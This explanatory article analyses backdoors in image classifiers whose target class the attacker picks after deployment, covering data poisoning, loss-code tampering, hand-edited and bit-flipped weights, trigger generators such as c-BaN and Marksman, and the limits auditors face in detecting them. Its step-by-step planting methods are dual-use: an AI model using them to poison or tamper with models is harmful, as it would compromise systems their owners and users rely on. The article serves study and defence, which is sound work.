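# Backdoors whose target class is chosen after deployment: how they work and whether they are harder to detect

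## Backdoors in classifiers and the position of the auditor

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the backdoor makes the model output a wrong class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. In most attacks in the research literature, the attacker chooses one target class before planting the backdoor, but some designs let the attacker choose it once the model is in use.

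Researchers have planted backdoors in language models, malware detectors and forecasting models, but most of what they know comes from image classifiers, often small ones. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, collections of tiny images of handwritten digits and of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, respectively. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection.

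### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Many models also rescale the scores into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. The model computes the scores through layers of simple units, called neurons. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds stored constants, and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) split such a model into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of internal features, and a few final layers, which turn the features into scores.

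During training, a program runs labelled examples through the model, measures the error with a formula (the loss function) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the model's rule for recognising a stop sign. Any such rule is spread over thousands or millions of weights, and the same weights can contain a second rule without anyone noticing.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the example that the field still uses. The example starts with two networks, one that classifies the image and one that checks for the trigger, and a switch that overrides the first network's output when the second detects the trigger. A customer who had specified the model's design would spot the extra network, so Gu and colleagues put both tasks into the weights of the single network the customer had ordered.

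Gu and colleagues trained a model to find traffic signs in road images and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training set they added copies of images in which a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, covered part of a stop sign, and they labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The model scored 89.3% on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered images, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Inside one of their traffic-sign models, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

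### Why an ordinary test misses it

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, since a customer will reject a model with poor clean accuracy before the backdoor can be used. Most attacks aim for a success rate above 95%, according to *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025).

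Some papers leave images that already belong to the target class out of the count, while others, including the one by Popovic and colleagues, keep them in. With ten equally common classes, keeping them in means that a trigger with no effect still scores about 10%. This matters for weak attacks but hardly at all for those that score near 100%.

Suppose a customer tests a backdoored model on 10,000 ordinary images and it gets 9,490 right, where a clean model would get 9,500. The gap of ten images is smaller than the sampling error, since a fresh sample of 10,000 images would typically move either count by about 22. The customer also has no clean version of the model to compare against and does not know the figure of 9,500. The attacker then adds the trigger to the same 10,000 images, and the model assigns 9,900 of them to the target class, an attack success rate of 99%. The customer's test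 could not measure this rate because no test image carried the trigger. Even if one ordinary image in a million contained the trigger by accident, the test would have only about a 1% chance of including one, and the customer would then see one more mistake among about 500.

Real attacks come close to these invented figures. In the digit classifiers of Gu and colleagues, a single-target backdoor raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes lowered it slightly. Testing on more ordinary images does not solve the problem, because the auditor has to look for inputs that nobody has supplied.

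### Three ways to plant a backdoor

An attacker who poisons the training data alters some of the training examples and needs no other access. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to a few images and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label version, the labels stay correct, so a person checking the examples finds nothing mislabelled. The share of examples the attacker must alter varies widely. Gu and colleagues succeeded on digits with 10% of the training set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, cites successful attacks with as little as 0.005%.

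An attacker can sometimes tamper with training data cheaply. Publishers of very large image collections often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attacker who buys domains on such a list after their owners let them expire. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the attacker's images from those addresses. For many popular collections, buying the domains on sale would have given an attacker control of a modest fraction of the data. Poisoning gives the attacker only indirect influence, because someone else chooses and trains the model. Choudhary and colleagues also point to evidence that poisoning can leave recognisable traces in the model's internal features.

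A company that trains models for others can change the data, the loss function and every training setting, so long as the weights it returns fit the customer's design and pass the customer's accuracy test. An attacker can also succeed with much narrower access. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) demonstrates an attack that compromises only the code that computes the loss. During training, that code adds the trigger to copies of the training images and rewards the model for doing well on both the real task and the hidden one. The attacker never accesses the stored data or the finished model.

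An incident in spring 2026 shows how an outsider could get into that position. Attackers uploaded a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training models, with hidden code that ran as soon as a developer imported the library (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*). The maintainers' notice, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), describes code for stealing credentials. Neither account mentions a backdoor in any model, but code that runs inside a training program could just as easily change the loss. Insiders have this access from the start. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code.

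**Editing the weights.** Here the attacker starts from a finished model and needs its file, a few sample images and no training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out a procedure for doing it by hand:

1. Switch off neurons one at a time, on about a hundred images, to find those that the model can spare.
2. Among these, pick the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger, and enlarge the weights that feed them until the two kinds of image produce almost separate ranges of activity.
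3. Strengthen the connections from these neurons to the score of the target class.

Across four datasets and four network designs, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about 3%. *ROBBIN* (2026) develops a variant of this approach that flips bits of the weights in a computer's memory while the model is running.

A public repository is the natural setting for a supply-chain attack. An attacker downloads a popular model, edits it and uploads it again under a name that a hurried user will mistake for the original. Reese and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration of this attack with a language model. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest such repository, and users do not always check what they download. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found a model in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a leading repository, whose file did not match its published checksum.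 None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

A backdoor in a downloaded model can also survive further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on triggered ones. The trigger reduced the accuracy of a clean model retrained in the same way by only about two points. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists later attacks that exploit this by publishing a backdoored encoder, which passes the backdoor on to many downstream classifiers.

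It is uncertain how often such attacks happen outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories. That is some reassurance, but only about backdoors that those detectors can recognise. Cruder tampering does occur. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads between them. The attackers had hidden ordinary malware in the files and altered the template that wraps each prompt, but had not put backdoors in the weights.

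### What the auditor has to work with

The auditor is whoever must decide whether a model is fit to use, and their ability to find problems depends heavily on what they have access to.

| What the auditor holds | What it makes possible | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Submitting inputs and reading the answers, sometimes with the scores | A customer of an online service or a sealed program |
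| The weights | Examining them for oddities, and calculating how each score responds to a small change in each pixel | Anyone who has downloaded the model file |
| A small set of clean data | Measuring clean accuracy and trying possible triggers on real images | Almost every auditor |
| The training set | Looking for altered examples | An organisation that trained the model itself |
| A trusted model | Comparing the suspect model with one known to be honest | An organisation that is checking an update to its own model |

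An audit is black-box if the auditor can only query the model, and white-box if the auditor can also read its weights. Abad and colleagues note that papers on defences routinely assume access to clean data that was not used in training. Their other assumptions vary, and many are generous to the defender. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who buys a model for a safety-critical system and must check it before release, with only a few clean images and query access to a single copy of the model. They compare more than twenty earlier detection techniques and name two that work under those limits. The others need the weights, the training set, a collection of reference models, or a deployed system whose inputs they can screen.

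Some auditors have a clean earlier version of the model to compare against, unlike a buyer who downloads a stranger's model. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they ran for the European Space Agency, using models that forecast spacecraft telemetry and are not classifiers. Operators have to update such models regularly, so the entrants received the original clean model and its training data along with 45 updated versions, each with a backdoor. They did not receive the poisoned data used to make the updates.

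### Four different tasks

"Finding a backdoor" can mean deciding whether a model has one, naming its target class, recovering its trigger, or removing it. Success at one does not ensure success at the others. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) held separate contests for the first three on image classifiers in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, and the winning results differed widely.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
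|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a backdoor exists | Chance (%) that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Naming the target class | Share of correct answers (%) | 98.6 | 55.7 |
| Locating the trigger | Overlap of the predicted and true trigger areas (%) | 28.4 | 6.6 |

So a team could tell almost perfectly whether someone had tampered with a model and which class the attacker was targeting, but still be poor at locating the trigger. Entrants had the advantage of hundreds of example networks labelled with the correct answers, and each backdoor had exactly one target class. If the attacker can choose among all the classes, there is no single target to identify.

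Deciding whether a backdoor exists is harder in practice than one would expect from the 99.98 figure, because models without backdoors also have faults that can look like them. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes. Almost any model has adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered after training to exploit a weakness nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a problem throughout their programme, even though the test team trained its models to be as accurate and robust as it reasonably could. Popovic and colleagues regard any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This is sensible for a buyer deciding whether to install a model, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the supplier is dishonest.

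Recovering the trigger can help to settle that second question. In the space agency's case, Kotowski and colleagues wanted the trigger itself because an unusual manoeuvre can look like poisoning in telemetry, and an engineer who sees the pattern may be able to tell which it is.

An owner can attempt removal without any of the other steps, by treating every model as suspect and trying to clean it. Reese and colleagues point out that cleaning lowers accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and that it may only weaken a backdoor that is present. With detection, a missed backdoor goes into service, and a correct alarm may force the owner to discard an expensive model. The programme added contests on removal in its final year for that reason, and its closing report still lists complete removal as an unsolved problem.

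## What it means to choose the target after deployment

An attacker who plants a fixed-target backdoor cannot change its target later. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to get into a company's systems by fooling its face-recognition model. A fixed-target backdoor makes the model mistake the attacker for one employee, Bob. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his data, the backdoor stops working and the attacker has to plant another. With a retargetable backdoor, the attacker can change the trigger to pass as another employee, Alice, without modifying the model.

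### The condition

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, wrote this property down as two equations. Let f be the classifier, x an input whose true class is y, and T the trigger function, which is the attacker's rule for turning an input and a chosen target into a triggered input. Then:

- f(x) = y for every clean input x
- f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every input x

The attacker picks the target class c separately for each input, after the model and the trigger function are fixed. The classifier receives only an image, so the attacker has to encode the choice of c in the pixels.

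No real model meets either equation perfectly. Clean accuracy measures how close a model comes to the first, and attack success rate measures how close it comes to the second. Doan and colleagues tried every test image with every class except its true one as the target, so with ten classes each image gives nine trials.

The equations also need a limit on how much T may change the image. Without one, any accurate classifier would satisfy the second equation, even without a backdoor, because T could replace x with a stock photograph of class c. Doan and colleagues therefore define T(c, x) as x plus a pattern and limit the change to each pixel value to 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. Other attacks allow a large change in a small area, such as a sticker, so long as a person would still recognise the object.

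### Rules that leave the attacker no choice

Most backdoors follow simpler rules, in which T takes only x. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input goes to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the input's true class. A common version sends class y to class y + 1, and the last class to the first.

Suppose a model sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks, in that order. Under the y + 1 rule, the trigger makes the model label cats as dogs, dogs as trucks and trucks as cats. Each class is the target for some image, but an attacker with a picture of a cat can only get the label "dog". To get "truck", they would need a picture of a dog. The model can make six kinds of mistake, since each of the three classes has two wrong labels. An all-to-one backdoor aimed at trucks lets the attacker cause two of the six, the y + 1 rule three, and a retargetable backdoor all six.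 *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) accordingly groups the y + 1 rule with single-target attacks, and uses "multiple targets" only for attacks that can send the same input to different classes.

With two classes the distinction disappears, because each input has only one wrong answer. The best-known theoretical work on hidden backdoors, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), describes its aim as letting the attacker obtain any possible output for any input. But the definition it outlines covers models with two classes, and requires only that the attacker can flip the answer.

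*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) groups the simpler rules into one family. The attacker uses a single trigger and fixes a function G that assigns a target to each true class. X is the number of different targets that G produces, so X = 1 gives an all-to-one attack and X = K, the number of classes, gives an all-to-all attack. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) presents a backdoor outside this family. Its trigger produces a random wrong class from a range that the attacker sets in advance, so the attack has many targets but the attacker does not control which one the trigger produces.

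The table compares these rules for a model with ten classes, where 90 combinations of true class and wrong answer are possible.

| Rule | Answer to a triggered input | What decides the target | Combinations within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Class t, for inputs from one source class only | The attacker, at planting | 1 |
| All-to-one | Class t | The attacker, at planting | 9 |
| All-to-X | G(y) | The input's true class | Up to 10 |
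| All-to-all | y + 1 | The input's true class | 10 |
| Random within a range | Any wrong class in the range | Chance | Up to 90, none of them on demand |
| Retargetable | c | The attacker, for each input | 90 |

Adding targets can make a backdoor harder to plant. Wang and colleagues altered 0.2% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. They attribute the drop to the model having to identify which group of classes the image belongs to as well as detect the trigger. A retargetable backdoor doesn't require the model to identify the group, since the target does not depend on the image's true class y, but the model then has to determine the target from the trigger.

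### Attacks that resemble retargeting

A trigger can vary from image to image while the target stays the same. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a network that generates a different trigger for each image. They also trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image, and it still classified 88% to 97% of these images correctly, depending on the dataset. With matching triggers, the classifier assigned almost 100% of images to the target class, which was the same for every image in these experiments. The trigger therefore depends on the image x but not on the target class c. An attacker could instead use one fixed sticker per class, so that the trigger depends only on c.

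Some early attacks let the attacker choose the target, but only from a few classes. Doan and colleagues knew of two such attacks. One varied the strength of a single pattern and could target at most four classes, while the other hid triggers in an image's three colour channels and could target three. Both satisfy the second equation only for the values of c that they can target.

*T-Backdoor* (2026) extends the list for spiking neural networks, which process streams of brief pulses instead of still images. A trigger based on pulse timing succeeded more than 99% of the time with five targets on all three datasets and still worked well with nine on two of them. A trigger based on pulse rate worked well with four targets, but with five its success rate fell to 66% on one dataset and 79% on another.

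Wu and Zhang object that even Marksman is several backdoors in one model, because choosing the class also determines the trigger. Logically they are right, since holding c constant in the second equation gives an all-to-one backdoor with target c. A retargetable backdoor over K classes therefore always contains K fixed-target ones. The attacker has just as much freedom, because they can still use a different one for each image. This does not settle whether K backdoors in one model are easier or harder to find than one.

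An attacker can also choose the target after deployment by waiting until then to plant the backdoor. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) does this by changing a deployed model's weights in the computer's memory. The method finds the neurons most closely linked to a target class, computes a trigger that strongly activates them, and identifies which bits of the weights to flip. In one model, flipping 84 bits out of 88 million sent 92% of triggered test images to the target. *ROBBIN*, the more recent bit-flipping attack, also selects its flips to favour a single target class.

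Qi, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, overwrote a narrow slice of a finished model with a small network that detects the trigger. They connected its output to the target class's score with a weight of 1, and to every other score with a weight of 0. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.02%. Every triggered image gets the same class unless the attacker gains access to the model again and rewrites those connections.

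In both cases, the attacker chooses the target after deployment only because they plant the backdoor then. An attacker could also plant a retargetable backdoor in a deployed model and then change targets without modifying the weights again.

### Known classes and new ones

The story of Bob and Alice assumes that Alice already worked at the company when the attacker planted the backdoor. Yin and colleagues give each class its own trigger and add altered training images for every class, so someone hired later has no trigger. Marksman has the same limit because its trigger function learns from the classes that exist during training. Both attacks let the attacker choose among known classes, which is a weaker ability than choosing a class that did not exist when the backdoor was planted.

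An ordinary classifier scores a fixed list of classes, so a new class can appear only if the owner changes the system. The owner might enrol a new face in a system that compares photographs, or train a new classifier on top of a backdoored encoder. Because the owner, not the attacker, makes this change, the backdoor can still count as retargetable. However, the trigger function must now take c as a description of the target, such as a photograph, rather than as a number from a list the attacker had in advance.

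Research on adversarial examples shows that one photograph can be enough to specify the target class. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents a generator that is trained without information about the target class and receives a single sample image of it at the time of the attack. This requirement is modest, since an attacker who wants to impersonate someone can probably find a picture of them. But the generator exploits weaknesses that are already in the model, so it does not show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with the same flexibility.

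### How much the trigger must carry

With an all-to-one backdoor, the model only has to detect whether the trigger is present. The trigger for a retargetable backdoor must also specify the target class, and a short calculation gives the minimum amount of information this requires.

For an image x and K possible targets, the triggered versions T(1, x), T(2, x), …, T(K, x) must all be different, because the model always outputs the same class for the same image and must output a different class for each target. The trigger therefore needs at least K distinguishable forms. Specifying one of K equally likely forms takes log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for 10 classes and about 10 bits for 1,000, in addition to the signal that a trigger is present.

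An attacker who never asks for the true class needs only K − 1 forms, which lowers the figure for 10 classes to 3.2 bits. For two classes the figure is zero, because there is only one wrong answer. An attacker who tolerates some failures also needs slightly less information. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, gives a minimum of 2.9 bits for 10 classes and 9.2 bits for 1,000 at a 95% success rate.

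The calculation also shows the difference between choosing a target and having many possible targets. An all-to-all backdoor in a model with 1,000 classes has 1,000 targets, but its trigger carries none of these extra bits, because the image's true class determines the target and the attacker decides only whether to use the trigger.

An image can hold far more than ten bits. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and an attacker could in principle encode ten bits by raising or lowering ten of them. Yin and colleagues encode the target by placing the trigger in one of several blocks of the image and in one of three colour channels. With 30 classes they would use ten blocks, so the position carries 3.3 bits and the colour 1.6, which add up to the 4.9 bits needed to choose among 30 targets.

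It is hard to get the model to read the bits reliably while it still performs its normal task. The early attack with four pattern strengths conveyed only two bits, even though its images could hold far more. The minimum number of bits also does not indicate how many training images an attacker must alter or how many weights must change.

If the target class did not exist when the backdoor was planted, K is the number of classes that could later become the target. If the target could be any of the world's eight billion people, the trigger needs at least 33 bits to identify one person.

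### An honest model that meets the condition

Suppose an honest company trains a model on clean data, and someone later discovers that a small change to any image can make the model predict any class. This model has a retargetable backdoor if we go by the two equations alone.

Such models are common. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) found single, almost invisible patterns that push the answers of a model with no backdoor towards one specific class. Wu and Zhang's comparison of attacks lists universal patterns as uncontrollable, which is true of untargeted patterns but not of these targeted ones.

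In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained one network that takes an image and any chosen class, and returns a slightly altered image. They tested it on two standard, unmodified ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and ten random targets for each. With full access to the classifier, the network succeeded 98% to 99% of the time. Their condition for success is the same as Doan and colleagues' second equation, written in different notation.

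Some researchers would accept the label. Popovic and colleagues, as noted earlier, count accidental weaknesses as backdoors, as well as planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" for a weakness in a cleanly trained model that someone can exploit by applying one fixed transformation to any input. But if every such weakness counts, many ordinary image classifiers have backdoors, and the word no longer distinguishes tampering from a common flaw.

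Doan and colleagues argue that the trigger function's output is "qualitatively different from adversarial examples" because only the attacker has the function. But secrecy is not enough to establish that difference. Even if Han and colleagues had kept their network secret, anyone else with the classifier's weights could have trained another one just as good.

Doan and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that backdoors and adversarial examples are sharply distinct. They used a finished trigger function to poison the training data of a second classifier, and the attack worked almost perfectly there too, even when the second classifier had a different design. They suspect that training the trigger function is related to generating adversarial examples. If so, part of Marksman's success may come from weaknesses that a clean model would also have. Running the same trigger function on a clean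 model would show how large that part is.

The definition needs an exclusive advantage, which is the gap between the success rate of someone who holds the secret and the best rate an outsider could achieve with the same access to the model and the same limit on changes to the image. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly write that anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas exploiting a backdoor requires a backdoor key.

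They list three further differences. An attacker can plant a backdoor even if the honest training method would produce a model with no adversarial examples. The backdoor can also survive a check that the training followed the agreed procedure, because the attacker can tamper with the procedure's random numbers. And it can work with much smaller changes to the input. In their analysis, for an input made of d numbers, natural adversarial examples need a change of about √d, while their backdoor needs about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the changes are 100 for natural adversarial examples and about 2.5 for the backdoor. They prove this for particular simple models, so the figures do not carry over directly to the image classifiers in the experiments above.

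How much advantage a backdoor gives depends on whether outsiders have the model's weights. Against an undefended model whose weights are public, a backdoor adds little, since Han and colleagues' method already works almost every time. Outsiders without the weights have to train their generator on some other model and hope it transfers. When Han and colleagues tried this between two ImageNet models with different designs, the success rate was below 8% in both directions.

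That barrier is now much lower. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) achieved average success rates of 74% and 71% on models not used to train its generators. It used only eight target classes and a different limit on the changes, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, a backdoor that works nearly every time now gives its owner a smaller advantage over outsiders than it did in 2019. The advantage should be largest on models that resist adversarial examples, and where the attacker needs an unusually small or simple trigger.

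The honest company's model therefore has a serious weakness but no retargetable backdoor, since nobody planted the weakness and nobody has an exclusive advantage from it. This distinction makes auditing harder because the auditor is also an outsider. If the auditor finds small changes that can force the model to output any class, they have shown that outsiders can do this, which is also true of many untampered models. This is evidence of tampering only if the changes are clearly smaller or simpler than those that work on comparable untampered models.

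## Trigger generators trained together with the model

To use a retargetable backdoor, the attacker needs a working trigger for whichever class they choose. They could design one pattern per class by hand and train the classifier to respond to all of them. Or they could train a second neural network, called a trigger generator, that takes the desired class and outputs a trigger for it. The attacker trains the generator alongside the classifier, then delivers the classifier and keeps the generator secret.

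### c-BaN

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early design of this kind, the conditional backdoor generating network (c-BaN). The paper first presents two simpler attacks. In the first, the attacker pastes a block of random pixels onto the image. To allow several targets, the attacker assigns each class a separate region of the image, and the block's location determines the target. In the second, a network generates the block, but the block's location still determines the target. In c-BaN, the network also takes the target class as an input, so the block's pattern determines the target and the attacker can paste a block for any class anywhere in the image.

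The generator's inputs are a list of random numbers and the target class, encoded as a list of zeros with a single one in that class's position. It does not receive the image. Fresh random numbers produce a different block each time, so every class has many possible triggers. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run a batch of ordinary images through the classifier and compute the clean loss, which measures its errors on them.
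2. Generate a block for each image and paste it at a random location.
3. Run the altered images through the classifier and compute the backdoor loss, which measures how far its answers are from the chosen targets.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the sum of the two losses, and the generator to reduce the backdoor loss alone.

The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real data. In c-BaN, both networks are instead trained to lower the backdoor loss. Salem and colleagues report attack success rates close to 100%. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier scored 92% on ordinary images, compared with 92.4% for a clean one.

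### Marksman

In Marksman, the attack by Doan and colleagues, the generator also receives the image, and it spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of pasting a visible block. The trigger function is

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ ε

where g is the generator. The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is the limit of 0.05 mentioned earlier. The generator is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into fewer numbers and then expands these into a pattern of the image's size. The class enters as a list of numbers that training can adjust.

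Training has two objectives. Let L be the loss function. For an image x of class y and a wrong class c:

- the classifier's weights should minimise L(f(x), y) + α · L(f(T(c, x)), c)
- the generator's weights should minimise L(f(T(c, x)), c) − β · ‖g(c, x)‖₂

In the first line, the first term represents clean accuracy and the second represents attack success on every target, since c ranges over all the wrong classes. The β term in the second line rewards patterns with a larger total size. Without it, the generator might produce a sparse pattern that changes only a few pixels.

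Doan and colleagues set α to 0.8 and say that the classifier has no backdoor at α = 1. That does not fit the formula, which would weight the backdoor and clean accuracy equally at α = 1. They presumably used a weighted average, with α on the clean loss and 1 − α on the backdoor loss. At α = 0.8, errors on ordinary images would then count four times as much as failed triggers.

The most effective trigger pattern for "truck" depends on the classifier's current weights, and training the classifier on that pattern changes those weights. The training program therefore updates either the generator or the classifier while holding the other fixed. If the patterns changed at every step, the classifier would constantly have to learn new ones, and Doan and colleagues write that training would then converge very slowly.

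The solution, adapted from reinforcement learning, is to keep two copies of the generator. One makes the triggers that the classifier trains on and stays frozen for an epoch, a full pass through the training data. The other improves at every step and replaces the first at the end of the epoch. The classifier therefore has a whole epoch to learn each set of patterns.

### Where the choice of target is stored

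After training, the classifier responds to a family of patterns. Some make it output "cat", others "dog" or "truck". Its weights don't encode which class the attacker will choose. The generator takes the name of a class and produces a pattern that makes the classifier output that class.

The attacker keeps the generator, so an auditor cannot examine it. But the classifier's responses to the generator's triggers are all in the delivered weights. Anyone with the weights could in principle freeze the classifier and train a new generator against it, although the new generator might produce ordinary adversarial examples instead of the planted patterns.

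It is also unclear how much a Marksman trigger depends on the image. The generator receives x, but its objective does not penalise returning the same pattern for every image with the same target. Nguyen and Tran had to train their classifier specifically to reject triggers generated for other images. This dependence matters because, as Salem and colleagues point out, a defender can extract a fixed trigger from a single captured image and retrain the model to ignore it. If Marksman's generator produces one pattern per class, a defender who has both a triggered image and the original could subtract one from the other to get the trigger for that class.

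### Results at 10% poisoning

Doan and colleagues tested Marksman on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. For comparison, they extended three older attacks by giving each class its own trigger: a small patch, a faint reflection of another picture, or a slight warping of the image. The table shows attack success rates in per cent when 10% of the training examples carry a trigger. The last column shows Marksman's clean accuracy, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

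| Dataset | Classes | Patches | Reflections | Warping | Marksman | Marksman's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 98.3 (−0.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7 | 73.0 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 (−0.5) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37.6 | 80.2 | 1.2 | 99.7 | 97.9 (−1.0) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.3 | 13.7 | 37.6 | 99.9 | 57.5 (−0.4) |

The 0.3% for patches on TinyImageNet means they had almost no effect. A classifier that mislabels 42% of ordinary images, with its errors spread evenly over the 199 wrong classes, would choose any given wrong class about 0.2% of the time.

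Average success rates also don't show how many target classes an attacker can reliably choose from. On MNIST, reflections succeeded 95% of the time for one target class and 0.6% for another, so an attacker could rely on only a few of the ten classes. Marksman succeeded at least 99.9% of the time for every class on CIFAR-10.

The older attacks do work if the attacker poisons more data. At 50% poisoning, patches succeeded 99.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.1% on TinyImageNet, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points on both. Marksman lost less than one point on either. On these figures, the generator's main benefit is preserving clean accuracy, since separate patches can already retarget the attack.

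In *FFCBA*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-ran Marksman on CIFAR-10, a set of 90 animal species and 100 ImageNet classes. The success rate was again between 99.5% and 100%. The loss in clean accuracy varied more, from under one point in three of the six tests to 3.8 and 7.2 points in the two with ImageNet classes. They were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to tune Marksman carefully, but the result still casts doubt on the claim that Marksman barely reduces clean accuracy.

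### What "10%" means

Marksman did much worse in a second re-run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, considered an attacker who can alter the training data once but cannot influence the training itself. They trained Marksman's generator as its designers had, used it to poison a fixed 10% of the images, and then trained a new classifier on the poisoned data. They did the same with separate patches. Success rates are again in per cent.

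| Dataset | Patches, original test | Patches, fixed data | Marksman, original test | Marksman, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 37.5 |
| GTSRB | 37.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 32.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.3 | 5.0 | 99.9 | 4.1 |

Huang and colleagues attribute Marksman's collapse to applying the 10% poisoning rate to a fixed dataset instead of to each training batch. The original attack adds triggers to a new 10% of the images in every batch. Over Marksman's original 500 epochs, each CIFAR-10 image would receive a trigger about 50 times, or five to six times for each of its nine wrong classes, and the classifier would also train on the clean version about 450 times. In the fixed data, 5,000 of the 50,000 images carry one trigger each, and the classifier never trains on their clean versions. The difference is greatest with many classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000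 training images, the fixed data contain about 50 triggered examples per class, whereas 500 epochs of fresh triggers would supply about 25,000.

This does not explain why patches did so much better in the second experiment than in the first. Each team designed its own patches, and the first team's may have been hard to learn. Separate patches can probably do better than 48.7% with ten classes. With 200 classes, they failed in both experiments at this poisoning rate, so the case for a generator is strongest there, provided that the attacker runs the training.

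### How much of the attack is in the weights

Doan and colleagues tested whether a finished generator would work on other models. They trained one together with an 18-layer residual network, froze it, and used it to poison the training of VGG11, an older and quite different design. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on GTSRB, and VGG11's clean accuracy was 90.4% and 97.3%. When they instead trained the generator with VGG11 and used it on the residual network, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on both datasets. They present this as evidence that an attacker who controls only the training data could use Marksman. The fixed-data results contradict that, unless the attacker can also supply fresh triggers in every batch.

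This transfer led them to conjecture the link with adversarial examples described earlier. If the conjecture were right, the attacker might have planted little in the weights, and an auditor inspecting them would have little to find.

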